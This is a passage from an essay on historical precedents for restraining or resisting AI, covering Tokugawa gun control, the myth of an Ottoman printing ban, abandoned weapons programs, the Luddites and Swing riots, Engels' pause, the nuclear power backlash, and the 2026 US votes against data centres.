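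Despite these village counts, the authorities did restrict guns. In what appears to be the same Matsumoto survey, officials inspected 1,040 guns and confiscated about 500. Village guns are also poor evidence about military strength, a subject on which Perrin was partly right. In 1607 the shogunate moved gunmakers to Nagahama and required them to get government approval for every order. It later paid them whether or not they made any guns. At Sakai, another gunmaking center, output fell from almost 3,900 guns in 1653 to 500 a year or fewer by about 1700. Japan's rulers knew about flintlocks, a more advanced design, from 1643 but never equipped their troops with them.

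Historians disagree about why military guns declined. Conrad Totman, in a review of Perrin that lupusyonderboy quotes, thought that "guns went out of style because war ended". Peter Lorge also thinks peace made guns irrelevant. Alexander Astroth's view is closer to Perrin's. He argues that the shogunate deliberately stopped gunmaking and innovation, which kept regional lords from arming themselves.

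These explanations are compatible, since peace could reduce the demand for guns while the shogunate restricted the supply. But they have different implications for AI. If Totman is right, Japan is hardly a case of restraint, because few people still wanted guns. Astroth's explanation would mean that a government did hold back a weapon it knew to be useful. But the shogunate had already beaten its rivals at home, and no foreign power was forcing it to keep up. No government has that kind of control over AI. Once foreign navies seriously threatened Japan in the nineteenth century, the shogunate urged the same lords to start making guns again.

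The revised history offers a better precedent in the limits on how people used guns. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. Lords and protesting peasants also seem to have had an unwritten understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and peasants who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. Villages supervised much of the gun use themselves. Enomoto describes one village that refused to renew a man's permission to use a gun because it judged him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted more.

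Raspberry Pi Magazine's reviewer noticed that Suleyman uses "containment" to mean eliminating a technology at the start of his book and something closer to regulation at the end. Tokugawa Japan failed at elimination but did fairly well at regulation. Similar regulation could help with AI if the danger comes from how people use it, but would help much less if a single badly trained system could do great harm by itself.

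Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to a different origin, the Allied occupation after the Second World War, when police searched homes and the authorities had collected more than 380,000 hunting guns by March 1946. Japan did eventually give up most of its guns, but it did so because the Allies ordered it to.

### Did the Ottoman sultans ban printing?

akos.ma's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* reproduces a passage in which Suleyman and Bhaskar describe how the printing press spread across fifteenth-century Europe while the Ottoman Empire "tried to ban it". They say the sultan disliked the unregulated mass production of knowledge and considered the press an alien, Western invention. They count the attempted ban as a failure of containment because printing eventually reached the empire.

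Even if the story of an Ottoman ban on printing were true, it would be a strange example of a failed ban, because most people who want a pause on AI would be very happy with one a tenth as long. One common version dates the ban to 1485, and the first officially approved press for Turkish books opened in 1727, so the ban would have lasted about 240 years.

But there was probably no ban. As a graduate student at Harvard, the historian Kathryn Schwartz read a book that mentioned the order of 1485 as fact. She had read many Ottoman decrees but had never heard of that one. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Schwartz (2017) traced the citations back to find where the story started. Her former teacher Blair (2023) retells the search step by step in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*.

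The claim traces back to André Thevet, a French traveler who wrote in 1584 that Sultans Bayezid II and Selim I had forbidden their people printed books on pain of death. Thevet gave no evidence and knew no Arabic. He was also an unreliable author. The man who wrote the account of Thevet's voyage to the Americas sued him for publishing it without credit.

A century later the story was common, and a better witness, Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, denied it. He had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language. He agreed that the Turks didn't print their books, but said a ban was not the reason. The rumor continued, and in the late eighteenth century an official at the French royal library attributed the ban to an ordinance of 1515, citing manuscript notes that nobody has been able to identify. Schwartz suspected that this claim also came from Thevet.

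The story lasted because it was useful to different people. European writers could present it as proof of Eastern backwardness. Ottoman and Arab writers of the nineteenth century saw the arrival of printing as the start of a modern age, and some used its history to argue for limiting the power of religion. In the twentieth century the historian Bernard Lewis gave the story scholarly authority, and Arabic translations of his work spread it further. The textbook chapter *Intellectual Advances and Religious Trends* still states it as fact.

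Schwartz also looked for the decrees behind the four bans that historians had mentioned. She found evidence of only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered that nobody should stop European merchants from selling Arabic books in the empire. In 1727 Ahmed III authorized Ibrahim Müteferrika to print books in Istanbul. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes her conclusion that the sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing".

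She could not prove that no sultan ever gave such an order, since old decrees get lost. Still, the evidence for a ban depends on one careless traveler, and the decree of 1588 would make little sense if the sultan's subjects risked death for owning a printed book. Jews in Istanbul had also been printing in Hebrew since 1493. There may have been a narrower rule, as Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, cites the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that an early report of a ban referred only to non-Muslims printing in the language of their Muslim rulers.

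### An economic model of the ban

Before Schwartz published her article, three economists had built a theory on the Ottoman case. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) tried to explain why the sultans adopted guns quickly but took almost three centuries to approve printing in Turkish. They argued that people pay taxes more willingly to a ruler they consider legitimate, and that Ottoman religious scholars helped persuade people that the sultan was. By this account, the sultans had reason to delay printing because it threatened the scholars' influence, whereas guns strengthened the sultans' soldiers.

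In the model, θ stands for how productively a society uses a new technology. It equals 1 if nobody uses the technology and rises to θ* at the most productive use. Output is S₀θ, and the ruler collects a share of it equal to β₀e^(γθ). The number γ is positive if the technology makes the ruler look more legitimate and negative if it does the reverse. The ruler's revenue is therefore

R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ),

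which rises with θ as long as 1 + γθ is positive. If γ is above −1/θ*, more use always brings in more revenue, and the ruler allows the technology freely. If γ is below −1, any use costs the ruler money, and a complete ban pays best. Between those values the ruler permits the technology only up to θ = −1/γ.

Suppose full use would double output, so that θ* is 2, and γ is −0.8. In units of β₀S₀, the ruler collects 0.45 with no use of the technology, 0.46 if θ is held at 1.25, and 0.40 with full use. A ruler who cares only about revenue will choose the partial restriction, although society would gain most from full use. The economists add a separate term for the cost of policing a restriction, which usually makes restriction less attractive.

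The model is a sensible account of why a ruler might block something useful, but nobody has measured γ for Ottoman printing. Coşgel and colleagues infer that it was strongly negative from the sultans' dependence on religious scholars and from how late printing came. If printing came late for other reasons, the delay doesn't support the model.

Later research also makes the scholars look less hostile. Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) shows that scholars checked the texts of Müteferrika's books and that several of them ran the press after his death. Calligraphers found work in printing too. Her evidence starts in 1727, so it doesn't show what scholars thought in 1500, and the economists argue that by the eighteenth century the sultans had other sources of legitimacy. She also notes that the religious ruling that approved Müteferrika's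 press excluded books on Islamic law, theology, commentary on the Quran and the sayings of Muhammad. That exclusion fits the model's partial restriction much better than the supposed sixteenth-century ban fits its complete ban.

### Why did Ottoman printing start so late?

Even without a ban, Ottoman Muslims printed almost nothing for a long time, seemingly in part because they were content with manuscripts. Shafir's *The Order and Disorder of Communication* describes a society that knew about print and chose to circulate nearly all its writing by hand. The same textbook that repeats the claim of an Ottoman ban notes that Mughal India had no ban, and that printing didn't spread there either, because copying manuscripts was a well-established practice.

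Presses in Istanbul produced only about 13,000 copies from 1727 to the end of the century, with long periods when they printed nothing, which also suggests that demand was weak. The evidence isn't decisive, because the excluded religious books might have sold best. Religious feeling may also have mattered. Pearse quotes an early European observer who wrote that the Turks thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if they were printed.

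Printing became a lasting industry in Cairo in the nineteenth century, once people had practical uses for it. *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East* (Blair and Zeghal, 2025) summarizes Schwartz's finding that the industry grew out of the city's manuscript trade. Officials used printing to communicate with their subjects, and private printers used it to make money. Many of them preferred lithography, which cost less than movable type and could reproduce the look of handwriting.

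So a useful technology can spread very slowly without anyone stopping it. This is a problem for Suleyman and Bhaskar's view that foundational technologies spread almost inevitably. It also means that a society that went without an invention may not have chosen to reject it.

### Counting technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, compiled the largest collection of possible cases, a project he began at Cambridge. He describes it as a list of about 160 candidates, many of which need much more investigation. He set out his argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay for a debate on law and the long-term future.

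The causes he gives vary widely. Some inventions came late because nobody had thought of them. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, appeared in 1733. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, people deliberately stopped a technology. A Soviet committee canceled an early computer network, and treaties ended American attempts to use the weather as a weapon in Vietnam. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

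Maas also includes "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban". Howell's article had appeared thirteen years earlier, and Enomoto's four years earlier. The ban was one of the few examples Maas picked out for his essay, so the less familiar examples may need even more checking.

He argues that lists like his are probably too short. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built and the arms treaties that failed, but canceled projects get little attention. Some decisions left no public record. People also tend to assume afterward that an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they overlook cases where someone gave up a promising one.

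This is a good point about memory, but it doesn't tell us how common restraint is. Records also leave out countless ideas that people dropped because they were useless. Dropping a useless idea isn't restraint, though it can look like restraint on a list of abandoned projects. Maas says, for example, that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries stored too little energy for long trips. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and it is hard to think of a target that needed Teller's bomb.

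Maas accepts that some projects ended because people thought they wouldn't work or would cost too much, and he says that restraint reflected real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion only "in a few cases". Those few cases matter most for AI. To identify them, a researcher would need documents from the time showing that the people in charge expected the technology to work and to be worth having.

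The list also has the opposite bias to Suleyman and Bhaskar's, since it leaves out the technologies that spread. Combining the two lists would give 160 cases of restraint out of 184, or 87 percent, but this figure is meaningless because a canceled Soviet network and the invention of farming don't belong in one reference class. The list is more useful for showing that restraint is possible, and Maas mostly uses it that way. He warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, such as a long period of development before there was anything to sell.

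### Giving up a large reward

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases that meet a stricter standard. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a case where somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would mostly fall on others or come much later. Heninger has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. The group also has a longer list of plausible cases it has not investigated, including airships and recreational drugs.

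Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Heninger estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Researchers around the world ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so the practice has been heavily restricted but not abandoned.

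In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa draws some general lessons from Heninger's work. Regulators can turn down enormous benefits because people blame them for approving harmful things but rarely for blocking good ones. Limiting a technology's use also slows its development, since engineers learn to make it cheaper and safer by building it.

Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Cooling the planet would benefit billions of people, but no company could charge them for it. Pfizer might have earned little extra by finishing its vaccine two months sooner. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they face a stronger temptation. Cases in which nobody could collect the reward are therefore weak evidence about whether AI companies would hold back.

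Norms within a small field can also collapse quickly. Geoengineering research was nearly taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke with the consensus. Within two years, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold. AI research has far more people and money than geoengineering did, so a taboo would be harder to establish.

### Weapons programs that governments ended

The strongest evidence of restraint comes from weapons. By Maas's count, states have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its decision can't be explained by impractical technology or a lack of interest in having the bomb. Sweden came close to being able to build a bomb before its government gave up the idea in the 1960s, and American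 pressure ended Taiwan's program in 1988.

These cases refute the claim that states never give up a powerful technology they could have. They are less useful for judging whether an AI pause would hold, partly because the states had such different reasons. South Africa's leaders no longer feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola and were preparing to negotiate an end to white minority rule. Taiwan was under pressure from the United States, which it depended on for its security. It isn't obvious who could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China over AI.

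Secrecy is another problem. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banned them worldwide three years later. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly kept developing the weapons. Heninger admits this weakens one of his examples, and he calls the nuclear record mixed. He also notes that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, so it is much less informative about a permanent ban.

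The number of holdouts that the world can tolerate matters even more. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which is better than thirty, so partial success was worth having. Korzekwa points out that one powerful AI system might be enough to endanger everyone, in which case a pause would have to bind every developer capable of building it. If there were ten such developers and each had a 90 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would comply would be about 35 percent.

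Inspectors could improve those odds if they could catch cheating early. Korzekwa thinks this would be harder for AI than for nuclear power, because a half-built reactor is easy to recognize, while a data center training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Heninger is more hopeful, because only a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of making AI chips, and regulators could start with those companies.

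## What do the Luddites and the nuclear power backlash show about resistance to AI?

Governments made the decisions that ended those weapons programs, but ordinary people can also resist a technology, by smashing machines, suing, striking or voting. This kind of resistance to AI grew quickly in the United States during 2026. *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, predicts that the economic part of the backlash will be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless".

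### A forecast from history

The essay opens in Venice in the early 1470s, where a monk and scribe named Filippo de Strata urged the city's ruler, the doge, to act against the new printing presses. De Strata thought cheap editions of Ovid were corrupting young girls. He also had a financial motive, since his monastery earned money by copying books by hand. The doge ignored him. The essay compares his moral complaint to Plato's doubts about writing and to later alarm over newspapers, radio, television and smartphones. It compares his economic complaint mainly to that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

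In this account, such protests fail because more people gain from the new technology than lose from it. Few Venetians were scribes, and anyone who could read gained from cheaper books. Few Britons were skilled textile workers, and nearly everyone bought cloth. Similarly, AI may leave junior lawyers with less work, but most people will notice only that legal advice costs less.

The author hedges this forecast heavily. AI threatens professionals, who are more numerous than skilled weavers ever were and have far more influence over politics and the press. The gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones could be longer than in the Industrial Revolution, and "maybe unbridgeable". The author ends by suggesting that the technologies that save the most labor face the most serious barriers, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's headline.

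Like Suleyman and Bhaskar's list, the essay includes only technologies that spread, so it can't show how often opposition succeeds. The author also sets a very high bar by counting opposition as successful only if it can "entirely block a new technology in the long run". A movement that delayed a machine by twenty years would fail that test, even though the delay could cover the rest of a 45-year-old weaver's working life.

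Readers raised other objections in the comments on Transformer. One argued that earlier machines extended human thought or replaced muscle, whereas AI replaces thinking, so the industries that might have absorbed displaced workers can automate too. Another coined the name "Ad Normalis" for the fallacy of dismissing worries about a new technology because people once worried about an old one that now seems normal. De Strata, for example, was right that printing would ruin scribes. A third thought the coalition against AI was already much larger than its predecessors. The first objection matters most, because if it is correct, the winners might not outnumber the losers this time. But it is a claim about what AI can do, so research on Venice or Nottingham could not settle it.

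### Who were the Luddites?

People still use "Luddite" as an insult for someone who fears or misunderstands machines. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) quotes David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, calling the expectation that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea".

The Luddites worked with machines every day. In the Midlands they were framework knitters, who made stockings on a frame that an English clergyman had invented in 1589. In Yorkshire they were croppers, who finished woolen cloth with heavy shears. In Lancashire many were handloom weavers. Their attacks on machines began near Nottingham in 1811, spread north in 1812 and had mostly died out by 1817. Their mythical leader, Ned Ludd, was supposedly an apprentice who had smashed two knitting frames in 1779. According to an interview published by the Rochester Institute of Technology, the Luddites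 sent employers letters in Ludd's name, threatening that his army would come if they didn't take down the machines.

The journalist Brian Merchant wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites, and discussed its argument in a podcast, Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026). He thinks the machines mattered less than how employers used them. The knitters' main grievance was the wide frame, which let less skilled workers make large pieces of fabric and stitch them into stockings that soon came apart at the seam. Employers also ignored laws, still in force, that required seven-year apprenticeships and set standards of quality. Before the violence, cloth workers had asked Parliament to enforce those laws, set a minimum wage and stop employers from paying in goods instead of money, but Parliament repealed the laws. Merchant also blames wartime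 trade restrictions that cut off exports to the United States.

Academic historians had reached similar conclusions decades earlier. In 1952 Eric Hobsbawm described much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", a way to pressure employers when unions were illegal. E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that the Luddites were defending customs and laws that had protected their trades. The revised account fits Nottinghamshire, where knitters often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed rates, better than Yorkshire, where the croppers wanted to get rid of shearing frames. But even in the woolen trade, Thompson found proposals to introduce machinery gradually, or to tax machine-finished cloth and spend the money on men looking for work.

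Transformer accepts most of this revision and uses it to explain why the Luddites lost. The textile industry employed as many as a million people, but active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, and most bands had fewer than a dozen members. On this view, the Luddites were a skilled elite, and the unskilled majority had little reason to join them.

But the government also sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men. The author cites the large majorities for these measures in Parliament as a sign that the Luddites had little support, but only a small minority of men could vote in 1812, and no women could. Magistrates offered large rewards and still struggled to find informers, which suggests that the Luddites' neighbors supported them.

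The Luddites' defeat has at least two possible causes, which imply different things about AI. If they lost because most people gained from cheap cloth, opponents of AI may lose for the same reason. If they lost because an unelected elite sent in the army, we can learn little from their defeat about what happens when the people affected can vote.

### Machine-breaking in the countryside

The best statistical evidence on machines and unrest comes from the later Swing riots. In 1830 farm laborers across England began burning barns and smashing threshing machines, often after sending threats signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Threshing (separating grain from its husks) had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

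In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) asked whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for notices that mentioned them, added machines recorded in farming surveys, and compared the results with a list of more than 3,000 riots. Their data cover 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one or more.

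This comparison alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and British farmers tended to avoid growing wheat on heavy clay, so soil influenced where machines were used. Farmers had not chosen their soil with riots in mind. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots. Before 1830, when there were few machines, these parishes had no more unrest than others, although there was little unrest of any kind to compare.

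The soil method implies that each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, while the simple comparison, with controls for other differences between parishes, gives fewer than 0.4. Much of the gap probably comes from missing records. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the effect of a single real machine is nearer 0.7 riots, which is still large.

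The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work, as it was farther away. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers once kept animals. Voth told the American Economic Association that the unrest was like a wildfire, in which the question is "why is the forest dry". A bad harvest and news of revolution in France and Belgium also helped start the riots.

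These results don't apply directly to the Luddites, who had different jobs and grievances. But the Swing riots weaken Transformer's explanation of why protest stayed small. The rioters were mostly poor laborers with no apprenticeship to protect, yet they produced the largest wave of unrest in English history.

The laborers may also have delayed mechanization. The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out few of them. Yet Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier discussion paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article leaves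 that claim out, so the claim deserves less weight than the finding about what caused the riots. Threshing machines did eventually spread, and by Transformer's standard the laborers failed.

### Did wages stand still?

The Luddites' reputation depends partly on what happened to workers afterward. Economic historians call a period in the early nineteenth century, when output grew but wages hardly did, "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described Manchester's slums in the 1840s. Robert Allen, who coined the term, estimated in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. People who expect AI to enrich its owners at the expense of workers often cite this period as a precedent.

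A real wage is a money wage divided by an index of prices. Historians have reasonable records of what many workers earned, but they disagree about what those workers bought and what it cost. Suppose money wages rise by 50 percent, food prices also rise by 50 percent and the price of clothing falls by 40 percent. If a family spends a tenth of its budget on clothing and the rest on food, its real wage rises by 6 percent. If it spends a quarter on clothing, its real wage rises by 18 percent.

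In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Feinstein built new series for earnings and the cost of living, then adjusted them for unemployment, family size and the costs of living in towns. He found that an average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, or about 0.2 percent a year. Gregory Clark later produced a more optimistic series, using different prices and weights. In *Pessimism Preserved*, Allen checked the sources behind both series. He accepted some of Clark's changes but thought that many made the index worse. When he combined the best parts of the two, the result was much closer to Feinstein's.

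Allen's comparison favors the pessimists on what workers could buy, but it doesn't settle whether employers kept the gains from machinery. Labor's share of national income depends on the price of what workers produce, not the price of what they consume. If *w* is the average wage, *p* the price of output and *Y*/*L* output per worker, then

labor's share = (*w*/*p*) ÷ (*Y*/*L*).

Suppose wages and consumer prices both rise by 40 percent, while output prices rise by 20 percent. Workers can buy no more than before, but wages relative to output prices (*w*/*p*) have risen by about 17 percent. If output per worker has also risen by 17 percent, labor's share hasn't changed.

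Nicholas Crafts thought something like this had happened. In *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution* (2023), he found that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, yet labor's share of income changed little. ITIF (2020), a think tank that favors faster innovation, cites an earlier version of his figures, in which wages rose by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by only 16 percent, leaving little gain for employers to keep. But these dates leave out the last two decades of the pause, and a period ending in 1840 is a harder test.

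The population was also growing very fast, which would normally push wages down. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) suggests that slow wage growth may therefore have been a good outcome.

Another dispute concerns how much people worked. Most wage series start from daily pay. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated annual incomes instead, and in a 2019 paper they attributed much of Britain's early growth to longer working years. The Adam Smith Institute published a skeptical summary of the paper. A family that earns more because it works more days has a higher income but less free time.

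The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) uses Crafts's work to argue that the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to AI. It says wages grew slowly during Engels' pause, but no more slowly than in the previous fifty years. Steam power spread gradually, and by 1830 Britain had only about 160,000 horsepower in use, roughly as much as 1,000 modern cars. War and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive, so the magazine blames politicians instead of machines. It concludes that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented.

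That conclusion may be right, but machines could ruin weavers even if the typical worker did no worse than before. The magazine notes that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, but the population also nearly tripled, so jobs roughly kept pace with it. Some trades did far worse than the average. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by well over half between about 1805 and the 1830s.

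In *The Economics of Technological Change*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) separates three questions that arguments about AI often run together: whether technology causes mass unemployment, whether workers can lose ground while productivity rises, and how technology affects the concentration of wealth. Engels' pause is mainly evidence about wages. On the pessimists' figures, it lasted for decades without mass unemployment, so The Economist's reassurance about jobs would not comfort someone worried about pay. Krugman says history can't predict what AI will do but gives context for any scenario.

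| Reading of the period | Why workers gained slowly or soon | Lesson for AI, if it follows the same course |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein's wages, with Allen's account of profits | Output rose, but owners took most of the gain | Wages may lag for decades unless governments share out the gains |
| Clark's wages | Workers gained more, and sooner | The market may pass on the gains without much help |
| Crafts | Productivity grew slowly, and food was expensive | The period says little about a technology that raises productivity quickly |

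On the evidence so far, Feinstein and Allen have the better account of living standards, but Crafts has a serious objection to blaming machines for how little they improved. A writer who cites Engels' pause as proof that automation holds down wages is relying on the claim that Crafts disputes. The pause does show that a country can go through an industrial revolution while most of its families see very little improvement for two generations.

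### What stopped nuclear power?

Opponents of nuclear power seem to have been much more successful than the Luddites. In the popular story, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the public, large crowds protested, and the United States stopped building reactors. If that story is accurate, an accident and public anger might stop AI as well.

This story doesn't fit the record of reactor orders, which collapsed before the accident. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, fewer than 30 in 1974, and only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

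Slower growth in demand for electricity explains much of the timing. Demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in ten years, roughly the time it took to plan and build a large plant. Growth slowed sharply after the oil shock of 1973. At 3 percent a year, a utility needs only about a third more capacity after ten years, so its need for new plants falls by about two-thirds. Utilities also canceled coal plants in these years, although no accident had frightened people about coal.

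Costs were also rising well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the construction costs of reactors in several countries. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, the cost per unit of capacity nearly tripled. Costs rose further for reactors still under construction at the time. These figures exclude interest, so they leave out much of the cost of delays.

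Opponents of nuclear power helped to raise its costs, so cost and opposition are not rival explanations. In 1971 a citizens' group won a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and the court ordered regulators to study the environmental effects of new reactors much more thoroughly. New safety rules also forced builders to change designs during construction. But regulation did not cause all of the increase. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused most of the rise between 1976 and 1987, and that building crews also became less productive. Nobody has separated the effect of protest from these other causes well enough to say how many reactors protest stopped.

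In a few places, opponents clearly decided the outcome. Austrians voted by 50.5 percent to 49.5 in November 1978 against starting up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. California banned new nuclear plants in 1976, pending federal approval of a way to dispose of the waste. On Long Island, state and local officials refused to approve an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, and it closed without ever operating commercially. Two of these decisions came before the Three Mile Island accident, and all three depended on a specific power to block a plant.

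France faced large protests in the same decade but kept building reactors. Its centralized government and single state-owned utility left opponents few places to intervene, and by the 1990s reactors supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. The different outcomes suggest that institutions matter at least as much as the strength of public feeling.

Even in the United States, the backlash did not end nuclear power. Utilities finished about fifty reactors after the accident, and American nuclear plants generated nearly three times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1979. Heninger counts nuclear power as a technology that people resisted despite strong incentives to build it. The fall in demand weakens that claim for the 1970s, because it left many utilities without a strong incentive.

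### The AI backlash in 2026

Opposition to AI in the United States neither began with nor stayed limited to the people whose jobs were most at risk. Michigan Public reported that by June, New York had moved closer to a law that would pause new data centers, and graduating students were booing technology executives who praised AI in their speeches. In September, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) described a backlash that united the left-wing senator with Donald Trump's former strategist. Some critics had already reclaimed the insult "Luddite", as in Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025), which objects to companies deciding on their own how society will use AI.

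The elections of November 3 gave opponents their clearest victories. Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures about data centers, more than half of them in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Several Ohio towns banned data centers outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Early reports gave lower totals because counting was still under way. On the morning after the vote, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reported that about two dozen restrictions were passing.

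The results in Texas may matter more than the local bans. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium on new data centers until the legislature acts. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a state tax break for data centers. Texas accounts for 41 percent of the new US capacity due in 2028, according to research that Curi cites. She reports that nearly two-thirds of the country's 2028 capacity could face delays. Goldman Sachs estimated that short-term moratoria put about 45 percent of planned expansion at risk. But most analysts Curi cites don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently, and builders had already started most of the data centers due in 2027.

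It is less clear that people voted on the basis of AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The poll is consistent with his view, since a voter can name several major factors and would often have chosen the same candidate without one of them. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, interprets the result as a demand for guardrails, but as a Democratic member of Congress she has an interest in that interpretation.

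Transformer's forecast was about the long run, so one election can't refute it. But the backlash has already achieved more than the word "fruitless" suggests, for reasons the essay missed. The essay predicted that people who gain from cheap services would outnumber workers who lose their jobs. Voters who opposed data centers, however, worried about electricity, water, land and noise, and many of them may use AI every day. These problems mostly affect the people who live near a data center, and only they vote in a local referendum.

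Data centers also give opponents of AI a physical target. Campanella (2023) called the Luddite comparison inapt partly because AI is "an indestructible digital tool", and suggested craft guilds as a better parallel. Although opponents can't smash a language model, a town can refuse to let a company build the data center that runs it. In this respect the opponents of 2026 look more like the opponents of nuclear plants, who used hearings, lawsuits and local votes to delay construction.

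Nuclear power is an uncertain guide to how much opponents of AI can achieve through delay. Utilities gave up reactors when demand for electricity was slowing, and they could burn coal or gas instead. AI companies want much more computing power than they have. They can also serve customers from far away, so a ban in one town may only move a data center to the next county or another country. But *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology stocks fell after the election on fears of a slower buildout, which suggests that investors expected the restrictions to cost the companies money.

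Local bans would also leave companies free to train dangerous models wherever they can build, so national law matters more for the largest risks. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. The bill would need President Trump's signature, however, and Irwin and colleagues warn that the winning Democrats agree on little. The framework knitters also sought a law to regulate their trade. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a weakened version of their bill, but the unelected House of Lords rejected it.

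## Does economic history predict a fast or a slow AI transition?

How much time governments have to regulate AI depends partly on how quickly it transforms the economy. Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions about this from economic history. Some extrapolate from thousands of years of accelerating growth in world output and think AI could make the economy double every few years or even every few weeks. Others note that American factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity and expect AI to take decades as well.

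Gross world product (the value of everything people produce in a year, adjusted here for inflation) doubled between 2000 and 2019. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which would double world product in less than three years.

### A series of jumps

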